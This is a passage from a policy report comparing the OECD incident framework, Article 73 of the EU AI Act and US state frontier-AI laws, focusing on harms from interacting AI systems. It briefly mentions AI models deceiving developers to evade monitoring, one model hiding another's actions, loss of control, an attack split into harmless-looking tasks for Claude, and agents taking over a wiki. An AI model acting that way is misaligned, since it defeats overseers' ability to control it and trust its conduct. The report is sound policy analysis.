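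Ten criteria, such as the country and the affected stakeholders, made the final list because they appear in at least three of the four resources. The selectors kept another 19 because they add important information that the first ten lack, and dropped 59 candidates. Criterion 24 is almost certainly one of the 19, since neither the recalls portal nor the monitor seems to have had such a field.

The question about interacting systems is optional. The seven compulsory criteria are the title, the description, the system's relation to the incident, information about the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. Perset and colleagues chose them as the minimum needed to understand an incident, its effects and its link to the AI system. They wanted anyone to be able to file a report, and a short compulsory list makes that easier.

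### How a system relates to an incident

Criterion 3 is the only compulsory one devoted to cause. The submitter chooses from six answers, which an annex to the framework explains.

| Answer | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Direct cause | The system was the primary reason for the incident, through a malfunction or erroneous output |
| Contributing factor | The system played a supporting or secondary role |
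| Failure to act | The system missed or ignored something it was expected to handle |
| Overreliance and intentional misuse | Someone depended on the system too much or misused it |
| Human error | A developer, operator or user made a mistake |
| Failure to comply with legal frameworks | The system worked as intended but broke the law |

Submitters can choose several answers, explain each in their own words and add answers that aren't listed. This is more flexible than the MIT causal taxonomy, in which a classifier has to pick one main cause.

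Even so, none of the six answers fits the two pricing programs well. "Direct cause" requires a malfunction or an erroneous output, but profnath's rule prescribed the price of $1,076 for a $100 book, however wrong it looks. "Contributing factor" is the natural choice, but it implies that something else was the primary cause, and here there was nothing else. "Human error" is perhaps the closest, because the annex includes incorrect configuration and inadequate monitoring by an operator, and both sellers let a program run without a price ceiling. But that answer leaves out how the two programs drove each other's prices up.

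The annex describes the first three answers as direct involvement and the last three as indirect. All the indirect ones concern either human conduct or a breach of the law. Bordeebook's program also affected the library indirectly, but through another program, and the annex has no category for that. The definition of an incident is therefore broader than the accompanying list of causes. To be accurate, a submitter would have to choose "other".

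Criterion 3 also covers all the systems in a report at once. If the library ticked both "contributing factor" and "human error", a reader would have to read the explanations to tell which answer applied to which program.

Criteria 8 and 9 are optional free-text fields for the names of the systems and of the organisations that developed or deployed them. A submitter can therefore write that profnath ran one program and bordeebook the other, a link that cannot be recorded in the AIID's separate lists. But free text is harder to sort and count, and criterion 9 puts developers and deployers in the same field.

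### What criterion 24 can hold

A submitter who ticks criterion 24 can explain the interaction in a short, character-limited answer. The wording improves on CSET's question, which was only whether the AI was interacting with another AI, because it requires the interaction to be linked to the incident. A careful submitter might therefore leave the box empty for a driverless car that hits another at a red light. But the framework has no test for what counts as "linked", so two submitters could disagree about the same crash.

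A blank answer to the optional question may mean that the systems did not interact, that the submitter didn't know whether they did, or that the submitter skipped the question. A researcher could therefore count the reported interactions but could not estimate from the reports how common interactions are.

The framework is unclear about what has to interact. The criterion refers to AI *systems*, but a summary elsewhere in the same document describes the topic as "the interaction of multiple models". The difference matters because one product often contains several models. For example, a chatbot may use one model to write its replies and another to screen them. If the screening model lets a dangerous reply through, two models have interacted within one company's product. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026), a review of 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents,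 found that the two terms lack clear, consistent definitions. It traces most official definitions back to the OECD, whose successive definitions made the problem worse.

The mixed wording of criterion 24 may come from its source. The "AI model" section of the OECD (2022) classification framework includes the question whether a system consists of "one model or several interlinked models", and criterion 24 is in a section with the same name. If the criterion is based on that question, it was originally about the make-up of a single system. But it could equally be based on CSET's question, because CSETv1 was also among the sources. Perset and colleagues credit several of their answer lists to the 2022 framework but give no source for this criterion.

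A failure between two companies' programs clearly fits the question, since submitters would presumably see the word "systems". But a count of the ticks could combine failures inside one product or company with failures between systems that have different owners, and the form has no box for telling them apart. To separate them, someone would have to read the short answers and compare them with criterion 9.

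### The library's loss on the OECD form

A well-informed librarian could fill in the form like this. Asterisks mark compulsory criteria.

| Criterion | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| 3. Relation to the incident* | Contributing factor; human error (no price ceiling); other (the programs reacted to each other) |
| 4. Submitter* | The library, as an affected stakeholder |
| 8. Systems | Two pricing programs and one purchasing program, versions unknown |
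| 9. Organisations | profnath and bordeebook each ran a pricing program; the library ran the purchasing program |
| 10. Severity* | Incident |
| 11. Harm type* | Economic/property |
| 12. Quantification of harm | Economic loss of about $976 |
| 18. Business function | Sales; procurement |
| 24. Interaction | Ticked: each seller's program set its price as a multiple of the other's, so both rose by nearly 27 per cent a round |
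| 26. Autonomy | High, with no human in the loop |
| 28. Steps to reproduce | Start at $100, multiply by 0.9983 and then by 1.270589, and repeat for ten rounds |

This is a good record because it names every program and its owner, explains how the programs affected each other, and does not depend on finding a defect in any of them. Criterion 28 has room for the arithmetic, so a reader could check the explanation. Because criterion 24 is a checkbox, a researcher could find the case without guessing the librarian's wording.

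Now suppose the library has only its invoice. The librarian writes a title, describes an overcharge, and ticks "direct cause" because the price looks like a mistake. The librarian then adds the library's details, the invoice, the severity and the type of harm, which completes the seven compulsory criteria. The report is valid, but it lists profnath's program as the only cause and doesn't mention bordeebook.

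Perset and colleagues want people to be able to add to existing reports as well as file new ones, so bordeebook could in principle supply the missing half later. It would have little reason to, since the library does not know that bordeebook played any part.

### How the OECD's monitor builds its records

The OECD plans to test the framework in its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which so far draws on news articles. According to the OECD, Event Registry, the service that groups the articles, passes on only events it has tagged with AI-related concepts, such as machine learning or facial recognition. This filter could exclude an interaction failure before any language model processes it. For example, a story about an absurdly expensive textbook might mention "algorithms" but not AI.

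A small language model then removes events that seem irrelevant, and a larger one checks the rest. The models also classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label, so an "incident" becomes a "hazard" if two of its three articles are labeled "hazard". After another model fills in the record, the system finds the ten most similar events already in the monitor, and a model determines whether the new event belongs with any of them.

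Timing also makes the causes of interaction failures harder to record. The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the model writes the summary and the other fields when the event first enters the database. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. The first stories about an interaction failure may report only a strange outcome, because explaining it requires comparing the systems' behaviour. An explanation that took a month to work out would probably not reach the original record.

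The threshold for harm does not keep failures between interacting systems out of the OECD's incident monitor, *AIM*. In November 2026, AIM classed it as an incident when Anthropic's Claude accidentally deleted a law professor's lecture notes, although the professor recovered the files. An overcharge of $976 would surely qualify if a newspaper reported it.

### What the monitor shows so far

The OECD does not yet appear to accept reports in the new format. Its methodology page describes open submissions as still in development, and in November 2026 the monitor's page still described it as an "automated media discourse monitor", in beta. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page calls the monitor "not the final product" and says the OECD started with the press because many incidents never become public.

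The monitor already uses part of the framework. Its OECD search page has filters for country, industry, AI principle, type of harm, affected stakeholders, business function, and the system's task and autonomy, all of which correspond to criteria in the framework. It has no filter for criterion 24, criterion 3, or the developer and deployer, and the individual records lack these fields too. Each record includes an AI-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard. This explanation could mention an interaction between systems, but a reader would have to find it by keyword among about 19,000 entries.

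Keyword searches would also return many false matches. For example, a search for records that name several systems would find a November 2026 record in the OECD's *AIM* about a study in which ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity directed shoppers to fake retail websites. As far as the summary shows, the three systems, each from a different company, made similar mistakes independently rather than by interacting.

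The OECD does not seem to have published any figures on interactions either. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the monitor's news reports into 14 themes and tracks how coverage of each has changed. The themes it highlights, such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks, concern the kind of harm or misuse, not how systems affected each other. The monitor has no field for recording interaction failures, so the report is not evidence that they are rare.

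### Whether the question should be compulsory

The OECD framework's definition of an incident covers failures between interacting systems, and the framework has a field for them whose answers a computer could count. This makes it a clear counterexample to the claim that incident schemas have no place for such failures. However, the field is optional, and the one large database that the OECD built to use the framework does not show it.

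There is a reasonable case for leaving the question about interacting systems optional. A person who has lost money to an automated system can describe the loss but usually can't know whether a second system played a part. If the form required an answer, many people would guess, and most would probably guess "no". Perset and colleagues also limit what the framework tries to do, suggesting that particular regions or sectors may want additional guidelines for collecting information about causes from those with privileged access to it.

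Criterion 3 weakens this defence because it is already compulsory and no easier to answer. To choose between "direct cause" and "contributing factor", the librarian has to judge whether a program malfunctioned and whether it was the primary reason for the loss. Someone who can attempt that can also say whether another system was involved, especially if "unknown" is an option. Submitters must currently judge the part that individual systems or people played, but they can skip the question of whether the systems interacted.

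National authorities can make criterion 24 compulsory without waiting for the OECD. The framework specifies a data format, and Perset and colleagues expect those who build reporting forms from it to make further criteria compulsory where that suits their purpose. An authority that received reports from companies would have more reason to require an answer to criterion 24 than a website open to the public would, because companies have logs of what their systems did.

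## Article 73 of the EU AI Act: serious incidents and the test of causation

The EU's AI Act puts the duty to report on companies. Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes recruitment software, credit scoring and safety systems for power networks. The provider must report every serious incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products against EU law, in the country where the incident happened. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73*, an annotated copy of the text, gives these deadlines, which run from the moment the provider (or in some cases the deployer) learns of the incident:

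| Event | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| "Widespread infringement" of EU law | 2 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A provider that is short of time may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days to act, and national authorities must immediately notify the European Commission of every serious incident.

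Deployers have a smaller role than providers. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* explains that a deployer that identifies a serious incident must tell the provider within 24 hours, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties.

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident occurs when "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" leads to one of these harms, either directly or indirectly:

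- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The Act's definition refers to a single AI system, whereas the OECD's refers to "one or more AI systems". Whether the Act's definition can cover a harm that two systems produced together depends mainly on the meaning of "leads to", which the Commission tries to explain in its draft guidance.

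### Whether the duty already applies

Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but there are good arguments that it binds hardly anyone before December 2027. The uncertainty comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its official text, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), states that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

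The Omnibus therefore postpones most of the rules for high-risk systems. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which delay only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. These sections now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Article 73 is in a later chapter, and the Omnibus changes neither its wording nor its date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems" in Digital Omnibus on AI* lists the duty to report as in force since August 2026, and adds that the Omnibus brought it forward for some regulated products.

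A provider whose system caused harm in autumn 2026 could cite either of two other provisions to argue that it did not have to report it. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has been postponed, so arguably no system has that status yet. Under the amended Article 111, the Act generally applies to high-risk systems already on the market before the postponed date only if their design changes significantly after it. The deployer's duty to inform the provider has also been postponed. Authorities have therefore probably received few reports under Article 73, if any, and nobody can yet judge from experience how it works for interaction failures.

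The guidance is unfinished too. The Commission had until 2 August 2025 to issue it under Article 73, but published only a draft, on 26 September 2025, and took comments until 7 November. In *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025), Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. At the end of May 2026, the Commission's consultation page, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), still offered only the draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since. The wording could still change, because the Commission's questionnaire, *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, describes the draft as a working document that does not prejudge the final decision. Meanwhile, Spain's AI supervisor has published its own guide to reporting serious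 incidents, described in Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance*.

### The but-for test when several systems act together

Under the draft, an incident or malfunction causes a harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form would not have occurred", or probably would not have. The AIID's editors also use this but-for test. The test applies to one system at a time, but that system need not be the only cause.

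Suppose two electricity network operators, A and B, share a transformer. On a hot afternoon, each operator's AI control system moves load onto the transformer to keep that operator's own lines from overheating. The transformer burns out if the total extra load exceeds 100 megawatts. The last row of the table adds a third operator, C.

| Extra load (megawatts) | Load if one system had not acted | Which systems pass the test |
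|---|---|---|
| A 60, B 60 | 60, so the transformer survives | Both |
| A 110, B 110 | 110, so it still burns out | Neither |
| A 60, B 60, C 60 | 120, so it still burns out | None |

When both systems were needed to burn out the transformer, both meet the test of causation, and each provider has to report. The draft can therefore handle at least some joint causes. When either system alone would have been enough, neither meets the test, because the other would have destroyed the transformer anyway. Courts often make an exception for such cases, but the draft contains none.

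The words "in its concrete form" may bring some of these cases back within the test. A transformer carrying 220 extra megawatts would probably fail sooner than one carrying 110. If the harm is described as "the transformer burned out at 3.10 p.m.", each system may meet the test, because without it the transformer would have failed later. If the harm is described only as "the transformer burned out", neither system does. The provider writes the description, so it has some control over whether its system meets the test.

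Whether the provider has to report also depends on what it knows. Article 73 requires a report once a causal link is reasonably likely. A provider that knew only about its own system's 110 megawatts would conclude that they had destroyed the transformer, and would report the incident. It would have grounds not to report only if it learned about the other system.

This gap is narrower when the two systems respond to each other. If B's system acted only because A's had pushed extra current onto B's lines, removing A's system would remove both loads, so A's system passes the causation test. Both systems fail only if each would have done the damage alone, which usually means both were reacting to something else, such as the heat.

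The gap widens when more systems take part. In the book-price example, both sellers' programs pass the causation test because removing either one stops the spiral. If a third seller's program also charged 1.270589 times profnath's price, and profnath undercut the cheaper of the other two, removing either bordeebook's program or the third seller's alone would no longer stop the spiral. Only profnath's program would then pass. If several sellers followed each rule, there could easily be no program that passed.

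### Harm without a malfunction

A system that passes the but-for test must also have had an incident or a malfunction. In the Commission's draft, a malfunction means that a function does not perform as intended, or that the system falls short of the performance stated in its technical documentation. The two sellers' programs did not malfunction in either sense, since each multiplied its rival's price by the number its owner had chosen. The operators' control systems also moved load when they were supposed to.

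The Act does not define "incident". The draft describes an incident as a deviation in performance that nobody planned or programmed, which again seems to require that one system depart from its normal behaviour. However, the draft also warns against strictly separating incidents from malfunctions, and gives four examples that could be either: misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and "unexpected system behaviour".

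The last example is broad enough to cover an interaction failure. A price of $1,076 for a $100 book would surprise both sellers, even though both programs followed their rules. But the draft doesn't specify whether behaviour must be unexpected given the system's design or only unexpected to the people who run it, so a provider could use the wording to justify either reporting or not reporting.

The draft also limits causation to systems used for their intended purpose or in a way the provider could reasonably have foreseen. It excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors. Setting prices automatically is the intended purpose of a pricing program, so the limit would not normally exclude the library's loss. The provider could argue that the seller was at fault for not setting a price ceiling, but this argument is weak because that mistake is easy to foresee.

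### Widespread infringements and other EU regimes

Article 73 has a separate category, "widespread infringement", for harm to many people at once. The term covers an unlawful act or omission that harms the collective interests of people in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or where the company concerned is based. It also covers unlawful practices with common features that are "committed by the same operator" at the same time in at least three member states. Two companies whose systems jointly caused harm in three countries would not meet the same-operator condition unless each had also acted unlawfully in all three on its own.

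Falling outside the definition of a widespread infringement has little practical effect, though, because the Commission's draft treats such an infringement as reportable only if it is also a serious incident. The provider must still report a serious incident that falls outside the definition, but usually has 15 days instead of two.

The rules on overlap with other EU laws matter more, because they do remove reports from Article 73. If the provider of an Annex III system already has an equivalent duty to report under another EU law, it has to report only breaches of fundamental rights under the AI Act. The draft names three such laws:

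- The Critical Entities Resilience Directive requires operators of essential services to report significant disruptions within 24 hours.
- The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.
- The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to report major computer failures.

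Medical devices get similar treatment. Article 73 does not apply to AI in cars, aircraft and ships, because the Act leaves these products to separate safety laws. If two driverless cars from different manufacturers misread each other and crashed, nobody would have to report it under Article 73.

Despite these exclusions, the event may still be recorded under NIS2, which defines an incident as an event that compromises data or services. That definition covers a power cut regardless of how many systems contributed or whether any was faulty, so in that respect NIS2 suits an interaction failure better than the AI Act does. But a NIS2 report concerns an interrupted service, and the operator that files it may not know that another company's AI system was involved.

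### The criticism that the guidance assumes one system

In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft assumes that each incident involves a single system and each harm results from a single event. They had already made this point in a response to the Commission's consultation. Two of the three work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that funds research on cooperation among AI systems, according to Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz's *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions*.

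They begin with harms that come from interaction between systems. Their examples are German petrol stations whose pricing programs reacted to each other and raised prices without any agreement, and similar reports about large online retailers in the Netherlands and Belgium. No single system failed in these cases, so they consider it outdated to look for one culprit.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also consider harms that build up over many events. In the Flash Crash of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and share prices collapsed within minutes. In simulations, language models that shared a fishery, a pasture or a water supply used it up. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers had given its model Claude a cyberattack split into tasks that each looked harmless. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft would not clearly make that attack reportable,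 because the harm came from many small tasks rather than one event.

Their third concern is harm to society. They describe how the Russian network Pravda fed pro-Kremlin stories into several AI models, which began to repeat the stories as fact. They fear AI systems can weaken democratic debate this way without causing any single identifiable harm. They also note that several insurers want to exclude systemic AI risks from their policies.

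They ask the Commission to make these changes:

- state that unexpected system behaviour can arise from interaction with other AI systems, as well as from a system acting alone;
- include cumulative, systemic and non-physical harms that result from several occurrences;
- recognise that several systems together can manipulate people or impair their ability to make informed decisions;
- open confidential channels through which whistleblowers, users, civil-society groups and researchers can report.

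Parts of this criticism go too far. The draft does not assume that only one system can contribute to an incident, since two necessary causes both count under its but-for test. "Directly or indirectly" also covers a system that acts through another one, as bordeebook's program did. Article 72, on monitoring after a product goes on sale, also requires providers to analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with other AI systems. The Omnibus did not change that sentence.

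The draft's examples, however, support the critics. All four examples of indirect causation involve a single AI system whose output misleads a person or organisation: a physician who misreads a scan, a lender, a doctor who misses an illness and an employer. A compliance officer who learned the rule from these examples would have no reason to look for a second system. The first change on the list would therefore be useful, and it would be easy to make because it adds a clause to an example already in the draft.

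The critics are also right about cumulative harm. The OECD's definition includes a "series of events", which the draft guidelines quote in a footnote, but the Act's has no such phrase. The Act already covers some non-physical harm, because its definition includes breaches of fundamental rights, which need not injure anyone. Guidance can explain the Act's definitions but cannot add a new type of harm to them. Fernández Ashman and colleagues describe the guidelines as legally binding from August 2026, but Article 73 provides only for guidance "to facilitate compliance".

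Most of these examples would fall outside Article 73 however the Commission worded its guidance, because the Act does not class petrol pricing, retail pricing or share trading as high-risk uses. The cyberattack involved a general-purpose model, for which the Act has a separate reporting duty. Article 73 would cover pricing and trading programs only if legislators added them to the list of high-risk uses or extended the article's reporting duty to other systems.

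The request for third-party reporting does not depend on that list, and it directly addresses the lack of evidence, because an affected customer may notice an odd outcome that neither provider sees as its own problem. The Act lets anyone complain to an authority about an infringement, but an interaction failure may not involve one.

BSA (2025), a trade association for software companies, asked the Commission to keep the definition of a serious incident proportionate and to align the Article 73 reporting duty with existing EU reporting rules. Closer alignment could lead to even more interaction failures being reported under those other rules instead of Article 73.

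### Two reporting forms

The European Commission has published one reporting template for high-risk systems and another for general-purpose models. The high-risk template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act* (2025), is still a draft. It has fields for one AI system's name, version, serial number and registration number in the EU database, but none for another company's system. It also has a free-text box for a comprehensive description of the incident, including "what went wrong with the system (if applicable)", the effects and the "likely causality". The final report has another box for root causes and causative factors.

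The words "if applicable" are useful because they let a provider report a harm without naming a defect. The form also ends with a statement that submitting it is not a conclusion that any listed system failed or contributed to the incident. A provider that knew about the other seller could explain the whole book-price spiral in the free text, but as with the AIID's descriptions, nobody could find such cases by filtering a field.

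The form also partly accommodates third parties. Submitters can tick "other" instead of provider or deployer, and the form has a field for the contact details of the "initial reporter". But this falls short of the channel that Fernández Ashman and colleagues want, because outsiders are not told that the form exists and have no protection if they use it.

The form for general-purpose models is based on Article 55 of the Act rather than Article 73. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models, those with "systemic risk", to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the Commission's AI supervisor. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates the template to 4 November 2025. The template follows Commitment 9 of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald,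 Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the nine items a provider must report to the best of its knowledge, including a root cause analysis and the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to the incident.

| | High-risk systems (draft template) | General-purpose models (Code of Practice) |
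|---|---|---|
| Subject of the report | One AI system | The model involved |
| Another company's system | No field | No separate item, but part of the chain of events |
| Cause | Free text on likely causality and root causes | Chain of events; the model's outputs, the inputs used and other contributing factors |
| Near misses | No field | Connected patterns found in monitoring, including data on near misses |
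| Later reports | Follow-up and final reports | Every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolution |

The Code's root cause analysis suits interaction failures well, though it does not seem to have been written for them. A provider must describe the outputs that led to the harm and what contributed to them, "including the inputs used". If its model was responding to another company's agent, that agent's messages were among the inputs, so a provider that followed the Code literally would include them, as far as its logs contained them. But it could not explain why the other agent had sent them.

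The Code also partly provides the third-party reporting that the critics want. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the Code's signatories must monitor media reports, research papers and incident databases for signs of incidents. They must also give downstream developers, users and others clear channels for reporting. However, these reports go to the company, so an outsider who blames two companies may have to persuade both.

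Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, describes a report that OpenAI filed with the Commission after its agents took over a dormant German wiki. Hennis doubts that the episode met the Act's definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, no infrastructure failed and there was no obvious breach of fundamental rights. The Commission did not reveal which provision the report came under. Hennis notes that, under the Code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier for a company to report a doubtful case. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report a more serious episode, the July 2026 break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, but that similar incidents in future may not be reportable. OpenAI owned the agents in both episodes, so neither shows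 what happens when the evidence is split between two owners.

### The book-price example and the shared transformer

Article 73 would not require a report of the library's loss, because the pricing programs do not meet its first condition, that the system be high-risk. National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines* lists the eight areas of high-risk use in Annex III, from biometrics to the administration of justice, and retail pricing is not among them. The programs are not safety components of a regulated product either. No report would be required even if the programs had learned their multipliers and so counted as AI.

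Suppose the two operators' control systems cause a failure in 2028, when the postponed rules for Annex III uses apply. The operators bought their systems from different software companies. A's system moves 60 megawatts onto the shared transformer. This pushes extra current onto B's lines, so B's system moves another 60 megawatts onto the same transformer, which burns out. A city district loses power, and a replacement transformer takes two years to arrive.

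| Test | Book prices | Shared transformer |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | No | Probably, as a safety component of critical infrastructure |
| Serious harm | Probably not | Yes |
| But-for test | Both sellers' programs pass | Both control systems pass |
| Malfunction | None | None |
| Unexpected system behaviour | Arguably | Arguably |
| Report under Article 73 | No | Depends on how the rule on other EU regimes applies |

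The book-price example would probably not meet the harm requirement either. The Commission's draft mentions a loss of more than 5 per cent of the purchase price, and the library lost far more than that. But the draft judges damage to property mainly by whether the owner can still use it, and the library can still lend out the book.

The transformer easily meets the harm test, because the draft's examples of irreversible disruption include a substation that takes years to replace. The control systems probably count as high-risk, because they are meant to keep power lines from overheating and the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. A vendor could not rule this out by calling its product an efficiency tool. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) explains that, under the Commission's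 draft classification guidelines, even an efficiency optimiser is a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.

Whether anyone must report the burnt-out transformer under Article 73 depends on who already reports under other laws. The draft guidance applies the exemption for such reporting to electricity as a whole, so only breaches of fundamental rights remain reportable, and it gives the example of a system that systematically cuts off power to low-income areas. On that reading, the operators would report the power cut under NIS2 and the resilience directive, and nobody would report it under the AI Act.

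The Act's wording is narrower. It exempts systems whose *providers* are subject to equivalent duties, and the providers here are two software companies that may not be subject to them. The draft is also inconsistent, because an earlier passage treats an irreversible disruption reported under NIS2 as a serious incident under the AI Act too. If the software companies do have to report, each has two days to do so.

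Each company would then file a form about its own system. A's provider might write that its system had moved 60 megawatts as designed, well within the transformer's limit, and B's provider could write the same. Both forms would go to the authorities in the country where the transformer is, which must also notify the Commission. An official could add the two loads together, which neither company could do alone. But the template has no field for referring to another company's report, so the official would have to notice that the two forms give the same date and concern the same transformer.

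## Incident reporting in the United States: state laws and federal guidance

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state authority. The laws define the term in almost identical words, and they cover far fewer companies than Article 73 of the EU AI Act. California's law, SB 53, has applied since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. Federal agencies published their own definition in October 2026, but only in voluntary guidance.

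The state laws leave some room for reporting harm to which several developers' models contributed, but very little for reporting harm that arose even though every model did what its owner wanted.

### Who has to report in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, places the reporting duty on "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that builds an agent on somebody else's model does not have to report anything, even if it holds the most useful logs.

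The act therefore divides incidents by who developed the models rather than by who owns the agents. Suppose an airline and a travel agency run agents built on the same developer's model, and the agents harm someone by responding to each other. If the harm is serious enough, that developer must report the whole event, because the duty covers any incident "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models". If the agents run on models from two developers, each developer reports separately.

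### The four kinds of critical safety incident

An event has to fit one of these descriptions:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs), or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a "catastrophic risk" that has materialised.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
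4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Evaluations designed to provoke such behaviour don't count.

The first kind can involve two developers' models, but only if one attacks the other. If developer A's agent broke into developer B's servers and altered B's model, and the altered model then injured someone, B would have to report it. A probably would too, since the incident arguably pertains to its model as well. Agents that only exchange messages change each other's inputs, not their weights, so most interaction failures cannot be of this kind.

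The second kind has the loosest test of causation. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. Neither of the two control systems that each moved 110 megawatts onto a shared transformer met the EU's but-for test, but both could plausibly count as material contributors, though SB 53 doesn't define "materially contribute". The act also excludes harm that a frontier model causes "in combination with other software" if the model did not materially contribute. This implies that such harm counts if the model did materially contribute, and the other software could be a rival's model.

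But the harm must also come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

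Even if both control systems ran on frontier models and the power cut caused $2 billion in damage, the event would not qualify, because moving load between power lines is not on the list. The word "foreseeable" may exclude other cases, since developers often cannot test in advance how their models will respond to another developer's. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage, so if trading agents set off another crash like the one in 2010, no developer would have to report the investors' losses.

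An interaction failure that injures someone fits best under SB 53's loss of control category, which has no minimum number of victims. For example, two delivery companies might use drones directed by agents built on different developers' models. If each agent changes course to avoid the other's drone and both pick the same new course, the drones could collide and injure a pedestrian. An official could reasonably say that nobody was in control of the flight paths. Each developer could reply that its own model had followed every instruction and would have stopped on command. The developers have the better argument on the wording, because SB 53 refers to loss of control of "a frontier model" and does not define loss of control.

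The fourth kind covers a model that deceives its own developer, and it requires no harm. Sidhu and colleagues point out that whether an event that has not yet caused harm is reportable depends on this clause. If developer A's model helped developer B's model hide its actions from B, the conduct of B's model might qualify, but A's model would have deceived a developer other than its own.

The book-price example fits none of the four. The programs were not frontier models, nobody was injured, and the library lost $976, about a millionth of the financial threshold. Even if both sellers had used frontier models to set their prices, the models' developers would not have had to report the loss.

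### What the state receives and what it publishes

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Members of the public, like developers, can report incidents confidentially through a portal linked from Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public.

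The reporting form needs to cover only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a model. A developer could explain an interaction in the statement, but none of the items specifically covers causes or other companies' systems. Developers who learn more later may amend their reports but don't have to. The Commission's draft form for a final report under Article 73, by contrast, has a box for root causes.

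The 15-day period can also start long after the incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, gives the example of a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic says the tip went undetected for 72 days. In an interaction failure, SB 53 does not require a developer that discovers the failure to tell the other developer, which may never learn that its system was involved.

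The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The office can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and it must produce an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information. The State of California's official listing for the annual report, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the first due date and as of August 2026 showed nothing filed, so there is no annual report yet to show whether developers have reported any incidents. Until the first one appears, the public will usually learn of an incident report only if the developer chooses to disclose it.

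Aggregation could also hide an interaction failure that two developers had reported. The office would hold both reports and could compare them, but SB 53 doesn't specify whether they count as one incident or two. Nobody outside the office could match the reports once it had removed the names.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The final text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), instead uses the same four kinds of incident as California's law. Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General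 Assembly), uses them too. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine calls SB 315's definition of catastrophic risk "virtually identical" to those in the California and New York laws.

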